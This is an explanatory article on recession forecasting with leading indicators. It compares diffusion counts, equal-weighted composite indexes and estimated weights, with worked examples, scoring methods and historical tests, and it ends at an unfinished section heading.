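# Diffusion indexes, equal weights and estimated weights in recession forecasting

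## Recessions, leading indicators and three ways to combine them

A recession is a broad decline in economic activity that lasts more than a few months. Since the 1930s, economists have tried to predict recessions with leading indicators, which are statistical series that tend to turn down before the economy does. Examples include building permits and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Any single indicator fails sometimes, so forecasters combine many into one signal. They can count how many indicators are falling, average the sizes of the movements with equal weights, or estimate the weights from data on past recessions.

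### How the United States dates its recessions

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, sets the reference dates for US recessions. A committee of its economists picks the months in which activity peaked and reached its trough, and the recession runs from the month after the peak through the trough month. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee treats depth, diffusion and duration as partly interchangeable. It counted the 2020 recession, which lasted only two months, because activity fell so far and so widely.

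The committee works mainly from six monthly series: real personal income excluding government transfers, payroll employment, employment as households report it, real consumer spending, real manufacturing and trade sales, and industrial production. It combines them without a formula, though in recent decades it has given the most weight to income and payroll employment. The official dates therefore already combine indicators by judgement, and the definition of a recession mixes diffusion and depth, the two quantities on which forecasting methods differ. A count of falling series measures diffusion, while an average of the sizes of their falls comes closer to measuring depth.

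Newspapers often use a simpler rule, two consecutive quarters of falling real GDP. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* gives several reasons for rejecting it. Two tiny declines would satisfy the rule. GDP is also only one measure of activity, and it is quarterly, while the committee mostly works by month. The 2001 recession did not contain two consecutive quarters of decline. A recession is a period when activity is shrinking, not one when it is low, which is why the NBER could date the end of the 2007–2009 recession to June 2009 although payroll employment did not pass its old peak until May 2014.

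The dates arrive late. Since the committee took its present form in 1978 it has announced six peaks and six troughs, with these delays in months:

| Peak | Announced | Delay | Trough | Announced | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | July 1981 | 12 |
| July 1981 | January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 | July 1983 | 8 |
| July 1990 | April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 | December 1992 | 21 |
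| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | July 2003 | 20 |
| December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | September 2010 | 15 |
| February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | July 2021 | 15 |

The San Francisco Fed's *Diagnosing Recessions* (2010) put the average recession at 11 months and remarked that the committee often announces a recession's start only after it has ended. According to the table, the recessions of 1990–91 and 2020 had already ended when the committee announced their start, and the 2001 recession ended in the month of the announcement. The committee deliberately waits until it is sure, and it has not changed a date since 1978.

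This is a problem for anyone who fits a model to the dates. Marcellino (2005) points out in *Leading Indicators*, a survey of the field, that a forecaster does not know whether the current month, or any of the several months before it, is a recession month. She can end her sample early and assume that nothing has changed since, or she can fill the gap with an estimate from series that move in step with the economy.

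### What makes a series a leading indicator

Geoffrey Moore, an NBER economist, drew up one of the early working lists in *A Tentative List of Current Indicators* (1950). His leading group had eight series, including new orders for durable goods, share prices, building contracts and average weekly hours in manufacturing. Residential building contracts turned down before four of the five business-cycle peaks between 1919 and 1938, with an average lead of about six months. Weekly hours led by a little under four months. The reasoning is mostly common sense, since builders sign contracts before they build and factories cut overtime before they cut staff.

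Marcellino lists the criteria for a good leading indicator that Moore and Julius Shiskin formalised in 1967: consistent timing, conformity to the whole cycle and not just its turns, an economic reason for the lead, reliable data, prompt publication without large revisions, and smooth movement from month to month. Moore had reported in *Varieties of Cyclical Behavior and their Consensus* (1950) that he and his colleagues had found no series with every property of an ideal indicator, and that at every turn of the cycle some series that usually lead are likely to lag.

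Recessions also have different causes. Marcellino attributes those of the early 1980s mostly to tight monetary policy, the one in 1990–91 to a collapse in expectations around the first Iraq war, and the one in 2001 to the end of the stock market bubble and over-investment. The basic reason to watch many series at once is that an indicator that reacts strongly to interest rates would have been well placed to signal the recessions of the early 1980s but perhaps useless for the later two.

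### From many indicators to one number

Share prices jump around far more than weekly hours do, so forecasters usually begin with standardisation: they divide each indicator's change by its usual volatility. They also flip the sign of series, such as claims for unemployment insurance, that rise in bad times. Write x_it for the standardised reading of indicator i in month t, and N for the number of indicators. A negative reading then always points towards recession, and the three methods look like this:

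- Diffusion index (the count): D_t = (100/N) × the number of indicators with x_it > 0
- Equal-weighted composite index: C_t = (x_1t + x_2t + … + x_Nt) / N
- Estimated-weight index: E_t = w_1·x_1t + w_2·x_2t + … + w_N·x_Nt, with the weights w_i fitted to past data

If every w_i equals 1/N, the third formula becomes the second. The best-known US leading index, published by the Conference Board (a business research group), is equal-weighted. Whether to keep the size of each change and whether to weight the indicators equally are separate decisions, so a forecaster could also reduce each indicator to rising or falling and then estimate weights for those readings.

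The methods can differ greatly. Suppose five indicators read +0.2, +0.3, +0.1, +0.2 and −3.0 in month A, and all five read −0.1 in month B.

| Method | Month A | Month B |
|---|---|---|
| Count (percentage rising) | 80% | 0% |
| Equal-weighted average | −0.44 | −0.10 |
| Weight 0.6 on the fifth indicator, 0.1 on each other | −1.72 | −0.10 |
| Weight 0 on the fifth indicator, 0.25 on each other | +0.20 | −0.10 |

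Month A is healthy by the count, while month B gets the worst possible score. The equal-weighted average reverses the ranking, making month A more than four times worse than month B. With estimated weights, month A's score can be positive or negative, depending on how the fifth indicator behaved before earlier recessions.

Which reading is right depends on what produced the fifth indicator's −3.0. If that indicator is building permits and credit has just dried up, the count misses the most important information. If the cause was a strike or a data error, the average is mostly noise. Month B is also hard to interpret, because all five indicators fell, but each by only a tenth of a normal monthly movement. The American Institute for Economic Research, which publishes the percentage of leading series that are expanding, concedes in *Forecasting Business Trends Part Four The Cyclical Score* that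 this count gives a series at a new high the same weight as one that has been slipping for months. It devised a second score for that reason.

If every reading has the same absolute size c, as in month B, where c = 0.1, the count and the average contain the same information, because C_t = c × (2D_t/100 − 1). Moore (1961), in *The Diffusion of Business Cycles*, worked out the equivalent relation between the share of industries adding jobs and the change in total employment, but noted that it does not hold in practice because industries differ in size and in how much their employment changes.

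Forecasters also have to decide how fast a series must grow to count as rising. Some subtract each series' average growth before dividing by its volatility. Employment growth at half its normal pace then counts as a fall instead of a rise.

A forecaster can also combine indicators at a later stage. A probit or logit model is a regression that turns indicator readings into a probability of recession. She can fit one model to a single index, or fit a separate model to each indicator and average the resulting probabilities. The order matters because a probability cannot exceed 100%. In month A the fifth indicator could push its own probability close to 100% but no further, so it would contribute at most 20 percentage points to an average of five forecasts. In the equal-weighted index, one extreme reading can distort the result without limit. Pooled forecasts therefore fall somewhere between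 the count and the average in their sensitivity to extreme readings. Much of the evidence that equal weights do well comes from pooling forecasts, and Marcellino notes that a composite index pools variables instead, so the evidence applies to composite indexes only by analogy.

The monthly values of all these indexes are erratic, so most users smooth them. Stekler and Zhao's *Predicting U.S. Business Cycle Turning Points Using Real-Time Diffusion Indexes* (2016) compares several ways of smoothing a count of 166 series. A six-month moving average gives the latest month a weight of one sixth, about 17%. An older formula from Sidney Alexander, who tested such counts as a forecasting tool in 1958, gives it five fourteenths, about 36%, so the smoothed index shows a sudden drop sooner, whether or not the drop is meaningful.

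The last step is to apply a threshold that turns the index into a yes-or-no signal. Alexander and Stekler suggested in 1959 waiting until the index has been below its peak for a set number of months before calling a recession. This rule is a form of smoothing, so it also shortens the lead time.

Thresholds can also be applied earlier, to each indicator separately. In a rule by Keilis-Borok and colleagues (2000), which Marcellino describes, each of N indicators has its own danger level, and the rule raises an alarm when at least N − b indicators have crossed theirs. In *Which leading indicators have done better at signaling past recessions?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Kelley (2019) chose a danger level for each of 17 indicators to separate past recession months from past expansion months as well as possible, then computed the share of indicators beyond their levels.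 Rules like these give every indicator equal weight, but they still involve estimation, because danger levels such as Kelley's are estimated from past recessions and expansions.

### Two meanings of "diffusion index"

Moore used "diffusion index" to mean the percentage of a set of series that are expanding, regardless of the size of each change. In his 1950 curve, built from 404 series, about 50% were expanding at the trough of July 1921, 90% a year later, 60% at the peak of May 1923, and only 25% by that autumn.

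The curve turned down well before the peak, but nobody could have used it at the time, because Moore treated a series as expanding in every month between its own trough and its own peak, and those dates are known only afterwards. Stekler and Zhao observe that such a historical index leads by definition. The business-cycle peak falls roughly where the peaks of individual series cluster, so the share still expanding has to start shrinking before then. Forecasters need the current version, which uses the sign of each series' latest change and is much more erratic.

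James Stock and Mark Watson gave the term "diffusion index" its other meaning. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* (2002), they standardised up to 215 monthly series and used principal components to extract a few common factors. The first principal component is the weighted average that captures as much as possible of the variation in all the series, given that the squared weights add up to one. They called these factors diffusion indexes because the old NBER indexes were also meant to measure common movement. Their earlier working paper, *Diffusion Indexes*, had more cautiously described them as "akin to diffusion indexes".

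Part of the literature still calls these diffusion indexes, but Stekler and Zhao object that they do not fit economists' conventional definition. The objection is reasonable because Stock and Watson's version keeps the size of every movement and estimates the weights, so it could drop sharply in month A while 80% of the indicators were rising. "Factor index" is the clearer name and leaves "diffusion index" for the count.

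Factor indexes also complicate the idea of estimated weights, because their weights depend only on how the series move together, not on recessions. *Improved Forecasting with Leading Indicators* (Heij, van Dijk and Groenen, 2007), which uses "diffusion index" in Stock and Watson's sense, proposes a compromise in which the weights are chosen both to summarise the indicators and to predict the target.

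### Scoring a recession signal

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of recession forecasts. Recessions filled 12% of the months between 1971 and Kelley's article, so a forecaster who never predicted one would have been right 88% of the time. It is better to measure the hit rate, which is the share of recession months that a method flags, separately from the false-alarm rate, which is the share of expansion months that it flags. A higher threshold for predicting a recession lowers both rates. Nine months ahead, Kelley's count of 17 indicators had a hit rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 15% when he required half of the indicators to signal a recession. When he required 80% of them, the rates fell to 26% and 3%.

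Those figures look better than they are, because expansion months are much more common than recession months. In 1,000 months with 120 in recession, the looser rule would flag about 100 recession months and 132 expansion months, so fewer than half of its warnings would be right. The stricter rule would flag 31 recession months and 26 expansion months.

The AUC, or area under the curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the index was lower in a randomly chosen recession month than in a randomly chosen expansion month. A value of 0.5 means no skill and 1 means perfect separation. If month B in the example belonged to a recession and month A to an expansion, the count would score 1 on that pair and the equal-weighted average would score 0. If A were the recession month and B the expansion month, the scores would be reversed.

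Only the ranking matters for the AUC. A forecaster who halved all her probabilities would keep the same value, and Camacho, Romeu and Ramallo (2026), in *Probabilistic Classification in Business Cycles Identification Based on Generalized ROC*, warn that this can make the measure misleading. The quadratic probability score, or QPS, does penalise badly scaled probabilities:

QPS = the average over all months of (P_t − R_t)²

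P_t is the forecast probability and R_t is 1 in a recession month and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. Diebold and Rudebusch (1989), in *Scoring the Leading Indicators*, applied probability scores of this type to the US leading index. Some authors, including Marcellino, double the squared gap, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. As a baseline, if 12% of months are recessions, a constant forecast of 12% has a QPS of about 0.106, and a constant forecast of zero has a QPS of 0.12. The count can't be scored directly because a share of indicators is not a probability, so it first has to be converted to one with a probit or logit model.

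Any of these scores makes a method look better than it is if the test relies on the data used to build it, or on figures that nobody had at the time. An out-of-sample test avoids the first problem, and using real-time data, the figures as they stood before later revisions, avoids the second. Kelley's rates come from neither an out-of-sample test nor real-time data, and he acknowledges that his data arrive with a lag and that agencies often revise them.

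Most people who ask for a recession warning want to know the lead time, the number of months between the signal and the peak. Hit rates can hide it. Berge and Jorda (2011), in *Evaluating the Classification of Economic Activity into Recessions and Expansions*, examine separately which indexes best capture the current state of the economy and which predict turning points. Recognising a recession already under way is also useful because the NBER announces recessions late. In backtests, all the algorithms in Michaillat (2025), *Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier*, detect the Great Recession by mid-2008, months after the December 2007 peak and months before the December 2008 announcement.

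But that is different from predicting the peak in advance, and a score based on months doesn't separate the two. The 2007–2009 recession has 18 recession months and the 2020 recession only two, so the longer one counts nine times as much, although each had a single peak to predict. At a nine-month horizon, an index that turned negative only in January 2008, after the peak, and stayed negative would be credited with nine of the 18 recession months, October 2008 to June 2009, even though it gave no warning of the peak. Its January reading would count as a forecast for October, its February reading as a forecast for November, and so on.

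## The case for counting how many indicators are falling

The economists who developed the diffusion index viewed a recession as a decline that spreads. When one firm's sales fall, it orders less from its suppliers and cuts its workers' hours, and the decline passes to other firms, industries and regions. Counting how many indicators are falling measures how far the decline has spread. It also needs no estimated weights, and one extreme reading cannot move the result far.

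### Why breadth is worth measuring

Moore (1961), in *Diffusion Indexes, Rates of Change, and Forecasting*, argued that the growth rate of total output cannot replace a count of growing firms or industries. Total output grows at the same rate however an economist divides the economy, so its growth rate does not show how many of the parts are growing. His example was durable goods. A larger share of durable-goods industries than of non-durable ones grew in expansions, and a larger share shrank in contractions, which showed that durable-goods industries move more closely together. Growth rates could not have shown this, because each durable-goods industry also swings more widely on its own, and that alone could make their total swing widely.

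Moore's colleague Arthur Burns, later chairman of the Federal Reserve, described two cycles in *New Facts on Business Cycles* (1961). One is the familiar rise and fall of total activity. The other, which he called "unseen", is the rise and fall in the share of activities that are expanding. In more than 600 series from 1919 to 1939, that share peaked perhaps six months or a year before total activity did.

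Burns also showed that the directions of individual series alone preserve much of the business cycle. He let every series rise or fall by one unit a month, according to whether it was in its own expansion or contraction, and added up the net percentages over time. The resulting curve had five clear cycles, with turning points almost identical to those the NBER had already chosen. This is good evidence that breadth belongs in the definition of a business cycle, but weaker evidence about forecasting, because Burns needed to know when each series had turned.

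Moore's explanation for why breadth turns early starts with profits. Late in an expansion, total profits are still growing, but fewer companies share in the growth. Companies with falling profits invest less, so orders for equipment rise in fewer industries while total orders still grow. Output, employment and payrolls follow. Total profits peak at about the time when as many companies have falling profits as rising profits.

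The most striking case is 1929, when the share of series in contraction rose from 48% in June to 71% in September, while industrial production fell by only 1% and factory employment did not fall. Moore ranked the five contractions between 1920 and 1938 by how widespread they were three months after the share of series expanding had dropped below half. The order exactly matched their ranking by eventual depth. But this result also relied on knowing the turning dates of each series. When Moore tried indexes that a forecaster could have computed at the time, the rank correlations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, and he saw only "a faint hope" of judging severity early.

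### What a forecaster gains by ignoring size

If one of N indicators switches from rising to falling, the percentage rising drops by 100/N points, however far the indicator fell. With 166 indicators, that is 0.6 points. A typing error, a strike or a change in tax law can therefore distort the index only slightly unless it affects many series at once. The forecaster still has to choose the indicators, but does not have to estimate how much each one matters.

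There is some evidence that a list of indicators can remain useful after the period used to choose it. Moore (1983), in *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators*, checked the 21 indicators that he had chosen in 1950 from records ending in 1938. At the six business-cycle peaks from 1948 to 1973, 89% of the turns in his leading group were early, compared with 80% in the older data. The average lead was 12 months, twice as long as in the older data. The length of the lead changed, but the group still tended to lead, and counting how many indicators are falling requires only that tendency.

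Counting is the best rule only if the indicators are equally reliable and their errors are independent. Otherwise, its defenders can still argue that errors in estimating weights do more harm than ignoring real differences between indicators. Stekler and Zhao kept equal weights for this reason. They also tried sorting their series into blocks and weighting the blocks differently, but found no significant improvement. They tested this on the same data they had used for the experiment, which should have favored weighting.

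Arthur Broida objected in 1955 that the growth rate of a total contains everything in the count plus the sizes of the changes, and forecasts no worse. Moore answered that the extra information can mislead. Totals are erratic, so analysts smooth them with moving averages, which round off peaks. Growth then appears to slow before the turn even if it did not. A count avoids this bias because rounding changes the size of a movement, not its direction. Moore left open Broida's claim about forecasting.

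### Why Moore's historical index had to lead

Moore's 1950 index moves only when a series reaches its own peak or trough. He gave the arithmetic in *Varieties of Cyclical Behavior and their Consensus*. If 80 of 100 series are expanding in one month, and 20 of those reach their peaks while 10 of the other 20 reach their troughs, then 70 are expanding the next month. The index therefore starts to fall as soon as peaks outnumber troughs.

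A simple case shows where the lead comes from. Suppose 85 series are all expanding, and five of them peak in each of 17 consecutive months. The NBER would place the business-cycle peak near the middle of this cluster, in the ninth month. The index is at 100% in the first month and falls from then on, so it peaks eight months before the business cycle does. It is at 53% in the ninth month and 47% in the tenth. The lead is half the width of the cluster, and it would be the same even if none of the 85 series had any power to predict the others.

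Moore (1961), in *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals and Recessions*, found that the cluster of individual series' peaks around each business-cycle peak stretched over one, two or three years. Stekler and Zhao put the average lead of Moore's historical indexes at about eight months before peaks, and an index of production industries had about the same average lead over ten interwar turning points. For the full set of 404 series, Moore (1950), in *Behavior of Selected Groups of Indicators, 1885-1940*, reported longer average leads of 12.1 months before peaks and 9.4 months before troughs between 1879 and 1938. Individual leads before peaks ranged from three to 33 months, so even a forecaster who could see the index turn would not have known when to expect the recession.

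The clustering of turning points was a real discovery. If series turned at random dates, the share expanding would fluctuate irregularly instead of moving in long waves, so Moore was right to insist that the pattern was more than arithmetic. But the eight-month lead is visible only in hindsight, because in the first month of the example nobody can know that the five series at their highest values have peaked.

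### Counting as the data arrive

Moore also computed a current index from the latest monthly changes of the industries in the Federal Reserve's index of production. Moore's index turned before all 14 business-cycle turns he examined between 1920 and 1954, with leads of one to 31 months. However, he dated the index's turns in hindsight, using a completed chart that included the later months.

The first forecasting test of such a count was Alexander's in 1958. According to Stekler and Zhao, he took the components of the same production index and recorded whether each had risen or fallen since the previous month. He used revised figures but treated each as though it had just been released. After smoothing, the resulting index predicted every business-cycle peak between 1919 and 1956, but it also predicted a considerable number of peaks that did not occur.

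A forecaster first has to trade speed against reliability when smoothing the index. Alexander fitted a curve to the latest seven months and used its value for the second-to-last month. This is the same as weighting the months by 5/14, 4/14, 3/14, 2/14, 1/14, 0 and −1/14, starting with the newest. Stekler and Zhao test his formula alongside the six-month moving average and exponential smoothing, which averages the new reading with the previous smoothed value. The table shows how many points each smoothed index falls when the raw count suddenly drops by 40 points and stays there.

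| Smoothing method | After one month | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's formula | 14 | 34 |
| Exponential smoothing | 20 | 35 |
| Six-month moving average | 7 | 20 |

If the drop reverses the next month, the first column shows the size of the false alarm, which is smallest for the moving average. If a recession is starting, the moving average reflects only half of the drop after three months, while the other two reflect more than four-fifths. Stekler and Zhao's remaining method, the Hodrick–Prescott filter, fits a smooth trend to all the data so far. It gave the least erratic index, but with a slightly longer delay in real time.

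Signalling rules involve the same trade-off. Alexander and Herman Stekler introduced their waiting period in 1959 because treating every fall from a peak as a signal produced a very large number of false signals. In 1977 Beatrice Vaccara and Victor Zarnowitz suggested a stricter rule that requires three consecutive declines. Suppose the index is 130, 124, 126 and 122 in successive months. It has been below its peak for three months, so Alexander and Stekler's rule with a three-month wait signals a recession. The three-declines rule does not, because the index rose from 124 to 126.

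The NBER's economists also used an index that reflects how long each series has been rising or falling. Each series scores +1 in its first month of increase, +2 in its second, and so on up to +6, with negative scores for declines, and the index is the average score. In *The Predictive Value of the National Bureau's Leading Indicators*, Frank Morris (1961) followed such an index of leading series from 1947 to 1957 and reported that it led the period's two recessions and two recoveries by 8 to 13 months. The index also went through an extra cycle between 1950 and 1952, when the economy only levelled off.

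Morris argued that no competent analyst would have forecast a full recession in 1951–52, given the government's huge military spending for the Korean War. He was probably right, but if an analyst must decide which signals to ignore, the success is partly due to the analyst's judgement. A test of the rule alone should therefore count the extra cycle as a false alarm.

### A test on 166 series

Stekler and Zhao returned to the method with 166 monthly series covering 1982 to 2014, a period with three recessions. The series include production, income, sales, prices, interest rates, employment and business surveys. From March 2005 they had a copy of the whole data set as it stood each Friday. For earlier years they used revised figures but included each one only from its normal publication date. They converted the series to growth rates or differences where necessary and reversed the sign of six,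 such as unemployment.

Their index is the percentage of series increasing minus the percentage decreasing, plus 100. It runs from 0 to 200, and 100 means as many series are rising as falling. If no series is unchanged, 110 means that 55% are rising and 120 means that 60% are. Each monthly value uses the figures released that month, so the May value includes data for April and earlier months.

The level of 100 is a late signal because many of the 166 series move with the economy instead of ahead of it. By the time falls outnumber rises, a recession has probably begun. A forecaster can get an earlier signal by raising the threshold, which means calling a recession while most series are still rising. The table shows the results for revised data and a six-month moving average. Leads are in months before the peak, and a negative lead means the signal came after the peak.

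| Signal when the index is below | 1990 | 2001 | 2007 | Mean lead | False signals | Their average length (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 3 | −2 | −1 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 110 | 12 | 6 | 13 | 10.3 | 4 | 11.5 |
| 120 | 13 | 8 | 15 | 12 | 4 | 23 |

The number of false signals is the same in every row, but they last longer at higher thresholds. Stekler and Zhao count two signals as one if no more than six months separate them, so short alarms can merge into long ones as the threshold rises. Multiplying the number of false signals by their length gives about nine months of false alarm at a threshold of 100, 46 months at 110 and 92 months at 120. The last figure is a quarter of the period from 1984 to 2014. Moving from 110 to 120 added less than two months of lead and doubled the time in false alarm.

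The QPS confirms that the index is often below the higher thresholds. For a yes-or-no forecast, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0 or 1, so the score equals the share of months that the rule got wrong. With the moving average, from 1984 to early 2006, the error rate was 13% at a threshold of 100, 39% at 110 and 58% at 120. A forecaster who never signalled a recession would have been wrong in about 6% of those months. The comparison is harsh on the rule, because the score treats a correct early warning as an error in every month before the recession begins. Even so, a signal that is on for much of an ordinary expansion gives its user little reason to act.

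Stekler and Zhao judge 110 the best threshold, with average leads of about six to ten months and three or four false signals, depending on the smoothing. The count has no fitted weights, but they chose the threshold after seeing how all three recessions turned out. It is therefore an estimate from three recessions, and its record on them probably overstates how well it would predict others.

The three-declines rule did worse as an early warning. With the moving average, its leads were zero, six and three months, and it gave 12 false signals. It did better after recessions, when the threshold rules kept signalling for many months and it did not.

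For the recession that began after December 2007, the index with the moving average and a threshold of 110 gave 13 months' warning on revised data but only three months' on the data available at the time. In real time it also gave two false signals between 2006 and 2014. With the Hodrick–Prescott filter, the lead was four months on revised data and three in real time, so three months is the fairer estimate of the warning this threshold offered. The threshold of 120 still gave 15 months' warning in real time, but its two false signals lasted 13 months on average.

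The threshold of 100 gave no false signals in real time. It signalled two months after the peak, which was too late to be a forecast but ten months before the NBER's announcement.

The weakest results came from turning the count into a probability. Stekler and Zhao fitted probit models to data ending in 2004, which contained two recessions, and applied them unchanged to the years from 2006. In real time, the model with the moving average had an AUC of 0.955 for identifying recession in the current month and 0.898 for forecasting it three months ahead. Yet the estimated probability of recession stayed extremely low as the recession began and passed 50% only when it was well under way. The AUC could still be high because most of the 18 recession months came after the estimated probability had risen. Stekler and Zhao conclude that the count works best with simple rules, though the finding is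 tentative because the test period contained only one recession.

### Against models that estimate their weights

Zhao published the study alone in 2020, after Stekler's death, and added a comparison with a dynamic factor model, a version of the factor index that also estimates how the common movements evolve over time. In real time, the count could identify the start of the 2008 recession earlier than the factor model. With the threshold of 100, its signals for the three recessions came four, zero and three months after the peak. A forecaster who waited for the first published fall in real GDP would have been six, seven and nine months late. These figures support using the count to recognise a recession quickly, but not to predict one.

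Mathy and Zhao (2023), in *Could Diffusion Indexes Have Forecasted the Great Depression?*, extended the comparison back to 1929. They rebuilt Moore's index from his 21 series or close substitutes, but judged whether each series was rising or falling in a given month using only data up to that month, often by comparing it with the same month a year before. The count peaked in May 1929 and fell in June and July, so a forecaster could have seen the turn a month before the business-cycle peak in August and three months before the stock market crash.

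The factor model turned at almost the same dates as the diffusion index, and in late 1931 it wrongly signalled a recovery that was more than a year away. A probit with a separate weight for each series fitted the 1920s almost perfectly and then failed. Its recession probability could jump from 0 to 1 and back within three months. Mathy and Zhao infer that, at these turning points, a forecaster lost little by ignoring how far each series moved and how much weight it should get.

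Moore chose the 21 series from records that ran to 1938, which limits that inference because the list already reflected how the series had behaved in 1929. The count had also been erratic in the 1920s. It signalled the 1920 recession only late in that year, and it rose and fell sharply several times from 1925 to 1928, so a forecaster in July 1929 would have had to decide that this fall was different from the earlier ones.

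### Counts published today

Several organisations still publish counts every month. The Institute for Supply Management, a US association of purchasing managers, asks its members whether orders, production and other quantities have risen, fallen or stayed the same. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports how widely employment is growing across industries, and the Federal Reserve does the same for the components of its production index. Some analysts count regions, such as US states.

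The usual formula adds half the percentage unchanged to the percentage rising. If 120 of 250 industries add jobs, 100 cut them and 30 stay the same, the index is (120 + 15)/250, or 54%. A reading of 50% means that as many industries are adding jobs as cutting them. Doubling the index gives Stekler and Zhao's scale, so 54 becomes 108 and their threshold of 110 corresponds to 55. Their thresholds depend on their mix of 166 series and on the smoothing, so they do not carry over to a purchasing managers' survey or an employment count.

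Unlike the employment counts, the surveys are cheap and prompt, because a purchasing manager can say that orders are up long before anyone has added up their value. Moore noticed that from 1947 to 1954 the purchasing agents' count for production was noticeably smoother than both the official production index and a count of that index's industries, and he could not explain why. The Conference Board includes the purchasing managers' new-orders index in its leading index, so the best-known equal-weighted composite already contains a count.

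## The case for an equal-weighted index of indicator changes

A count treats a 10% fall in building permits and a 0.1% fall as the same event. An equal-weighted composite index takes the size of each change into account but, like the count, gives no indicator extra weight for its past record. Supporters think that the size of a movement helps to show how serious a downturn is, and that past data provide too little evidence about which indicators to trust. The Conference Board's US Leading Economic Index, which it took over from the Department of Commerce in the 1990s, works this way.

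### How the US index works

The index has ten components. Six enter as monthly changes and four as levels.

| Component | Form in the index |
|---|---|
| Average weekly hours in manufacturing | Change |
| New claims for unemployment insurance | Change, sign reversed |
| New orders for consumer goods and materials | Change |
| New orders for capital goods, without defence and aircraft | Change |
| Building permits for private housing | Change |
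| S&P 500 share prices | Change |
| Purchasing managers' new-orders index | Level |
| Consumers' expectations for the economy | Level |
| Ten-year Treasury yield minus the federal funds rate | Level |
| Leading Credit Index, made from six financial measures | Level, sign reversed |

The four exceptions enter the index as levels for a reason. The purchasing managers' index is a count, so its level corresponds to growth in orders, and its monthly change would be the change in a growth rate. Likewise, when short-term interest rates stay above long-term ones, the negative gap lowers the index every month, not only in the month when it opened.

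The Conference Board's *Calculating the Composite Indexes* sets out the arithmetic in six steps. The first step computes monthly changes with a symmetric formula, 200 × (X_t − X_t−1)/(X_t + X_t−1). With ordinary percentages, a rise from 100 to 110 is 10% and the fall back to 100 is 9.1%. The symmetric formula gives 9.5% for both.

The second step is standardisation. The Conference Board takes the standard deviation v of each component's changes, computes 1/v, and rescales these values so that they add up to one across the components. It multiplies each change by the resulting factor. Suppose an index had only three components:

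| | Weekly hours | Share prices | Permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of monthly changes (%) | 0.4 | 3 | 5 |
| Factor | 0.824 | 0.110 | 0.066 |
| This month's change (%) | −0.4 | +3 | −10 |
| Contribution | −0.33 | +0.33 | −0.66 |

A movement of one standard deviation in any component contributes 0.33 to the index, even though the factors differ widely. Permits fell by two standard deviations, so they contribute twice as much.

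Third, the Conference Board sums the contributions, which here gives −0.66. Fourth, it adds a constant so that the leading index has the same average growth as the Board's coincident index, which combines four of the six series that the NBER's committee uses to date recessions. If the constant were 0.10, the month's growth would be −0.56%. Fifth, the Board cumulates these growth rates into a level, so an index that stood at 100 would now stand at 99.4. Last, it rescales the index so that its 2016 average is 100.

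Adding the constant of 0.10 every month turns contributions that sum to −0.05 into a small rise in the index, so any rule that counts monthly declines depends partly on the trend of the economy. The 2012 revision of the index fitted separate constants for the years before and after the end of 1983, because the coincident index had grown by 0.24% a month in the earlier period and 0.15% in the later one.

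Once a year, the Conference Board re-estimates the standardisation factors and recomputes the index's whole history. The index therefore requires estimates of volatilities, but a forecaster can measure these from hundreds of months of data without knowing when any recession occurred.

### What the size of a fall adds

The Conference Board also publishes a diffusion index of the same components. Its *How to Compute Diffusion Indexes* gives the usual formula and treats any change smaller than 0.05% as no change. The three-component example would score 33. If permits had fallen by 1% instead of 10%, the score would still be 33, but the composite's monthly sum would have been −0.07 instead of −0.66.

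Size is most useful for telling a recession from a slowdown, in which growth drops below normal without turning negative. Leading indicators weaken before both. Zarnowitz (1992), in *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*, describes a system that he and Moore designed for this problem in 1982. It uses smoothed six-month growth rates at annual rates, L for the leading index and C for the coincident index, and gives three successive signals of a peak:

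- First: L is below 2.3% and C is not negative.
- Second: L is below −1.0% and C is below 2.3%.
- Third: L is below 0 and C is below −1.0%.

The slowdowns of 1951, 1962, 1966 and 1984 all set off the first signal. Only the one in 1951 set off the second, and none set off the third. All three signals occurred around each of the seven recessions from 1953 to 1981. On average, the first came seven or eight months before the peak, the second two to four months before it, and the third two or three months after it.

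This is a good record, though Zarnowitz and Moore had already seen most of those cycles when they chose the thresholds. The signal that never gave a false alarm came after the recession had begun, so it provided no advance warning. The second signal offers the better balance, since it had one false alarm in the four slowdowns and still usually gave some warning.

### Standardisation is itself a weighting choice

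Equal weighting still involves a judgement about importance, because dividing by volatility is, as Zarnowitz points out, "itself a form of weighting". Suppose that during a recession weekly hours fall by 4% in total and permits by 25%. With the standard deviations above, hours fall by 10 units and permits by 5. Hours therefore pull the index down twice as far, although permits fell about six times as much in percentage terms.

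The method equalises the size of an ordinary month's movement, which in many leading series is mostly noise. Over a whole recession, this gives more influence to series that move smoothly through the cycle and less to erratic ones. Favouring smooth series is a judgement, though a sensible one, because erratic series are harder to read. In 1990, Charlotte Boschan and Anirvan Banerji proposed dividing by the standard deviation of the smoothed, detrended series instead, which would make the indicators' cyclical swings more nearly equal in size.

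The choice of components also affects how much weight each part of the economy gets in an equal-weighted index. Three of the ten components of the Conference Board's leading index measure new orders, so orders get 30% of the weight when the components are weighted equally. Their share was 20% until 2012, when the Conference Board replaced a measure of delivery times with the purchasing managers' new-orders index. Zarnowitz had warned that including several measures of nearly the same thing gives it unintended extra weight. Missing data can also change the weights. The OECD, which publishes leading indexes for its member countries, has routinely calculated them once 40 to 60% of the components were available, and a series that is not yet available has a weight of zero for that month.

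Before 1989 the US index had explicit weights. In 1967 Moore and Shiskin had scored each indicator out of 100 on their criteria for a good leading indicator, and the Commerce Department used such scores as weights. The 12 components of the index had an average score of 74 with a standard deviation of 5, so a typical weight was between 0.93 and 1.07 times the average. When the department switched to equal weights, the index hardly changed. Experts who had studied these series for decades could choose which ones to include but could not distinguish much among those they chose.

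### Why a broad group is safer than the recent best performers

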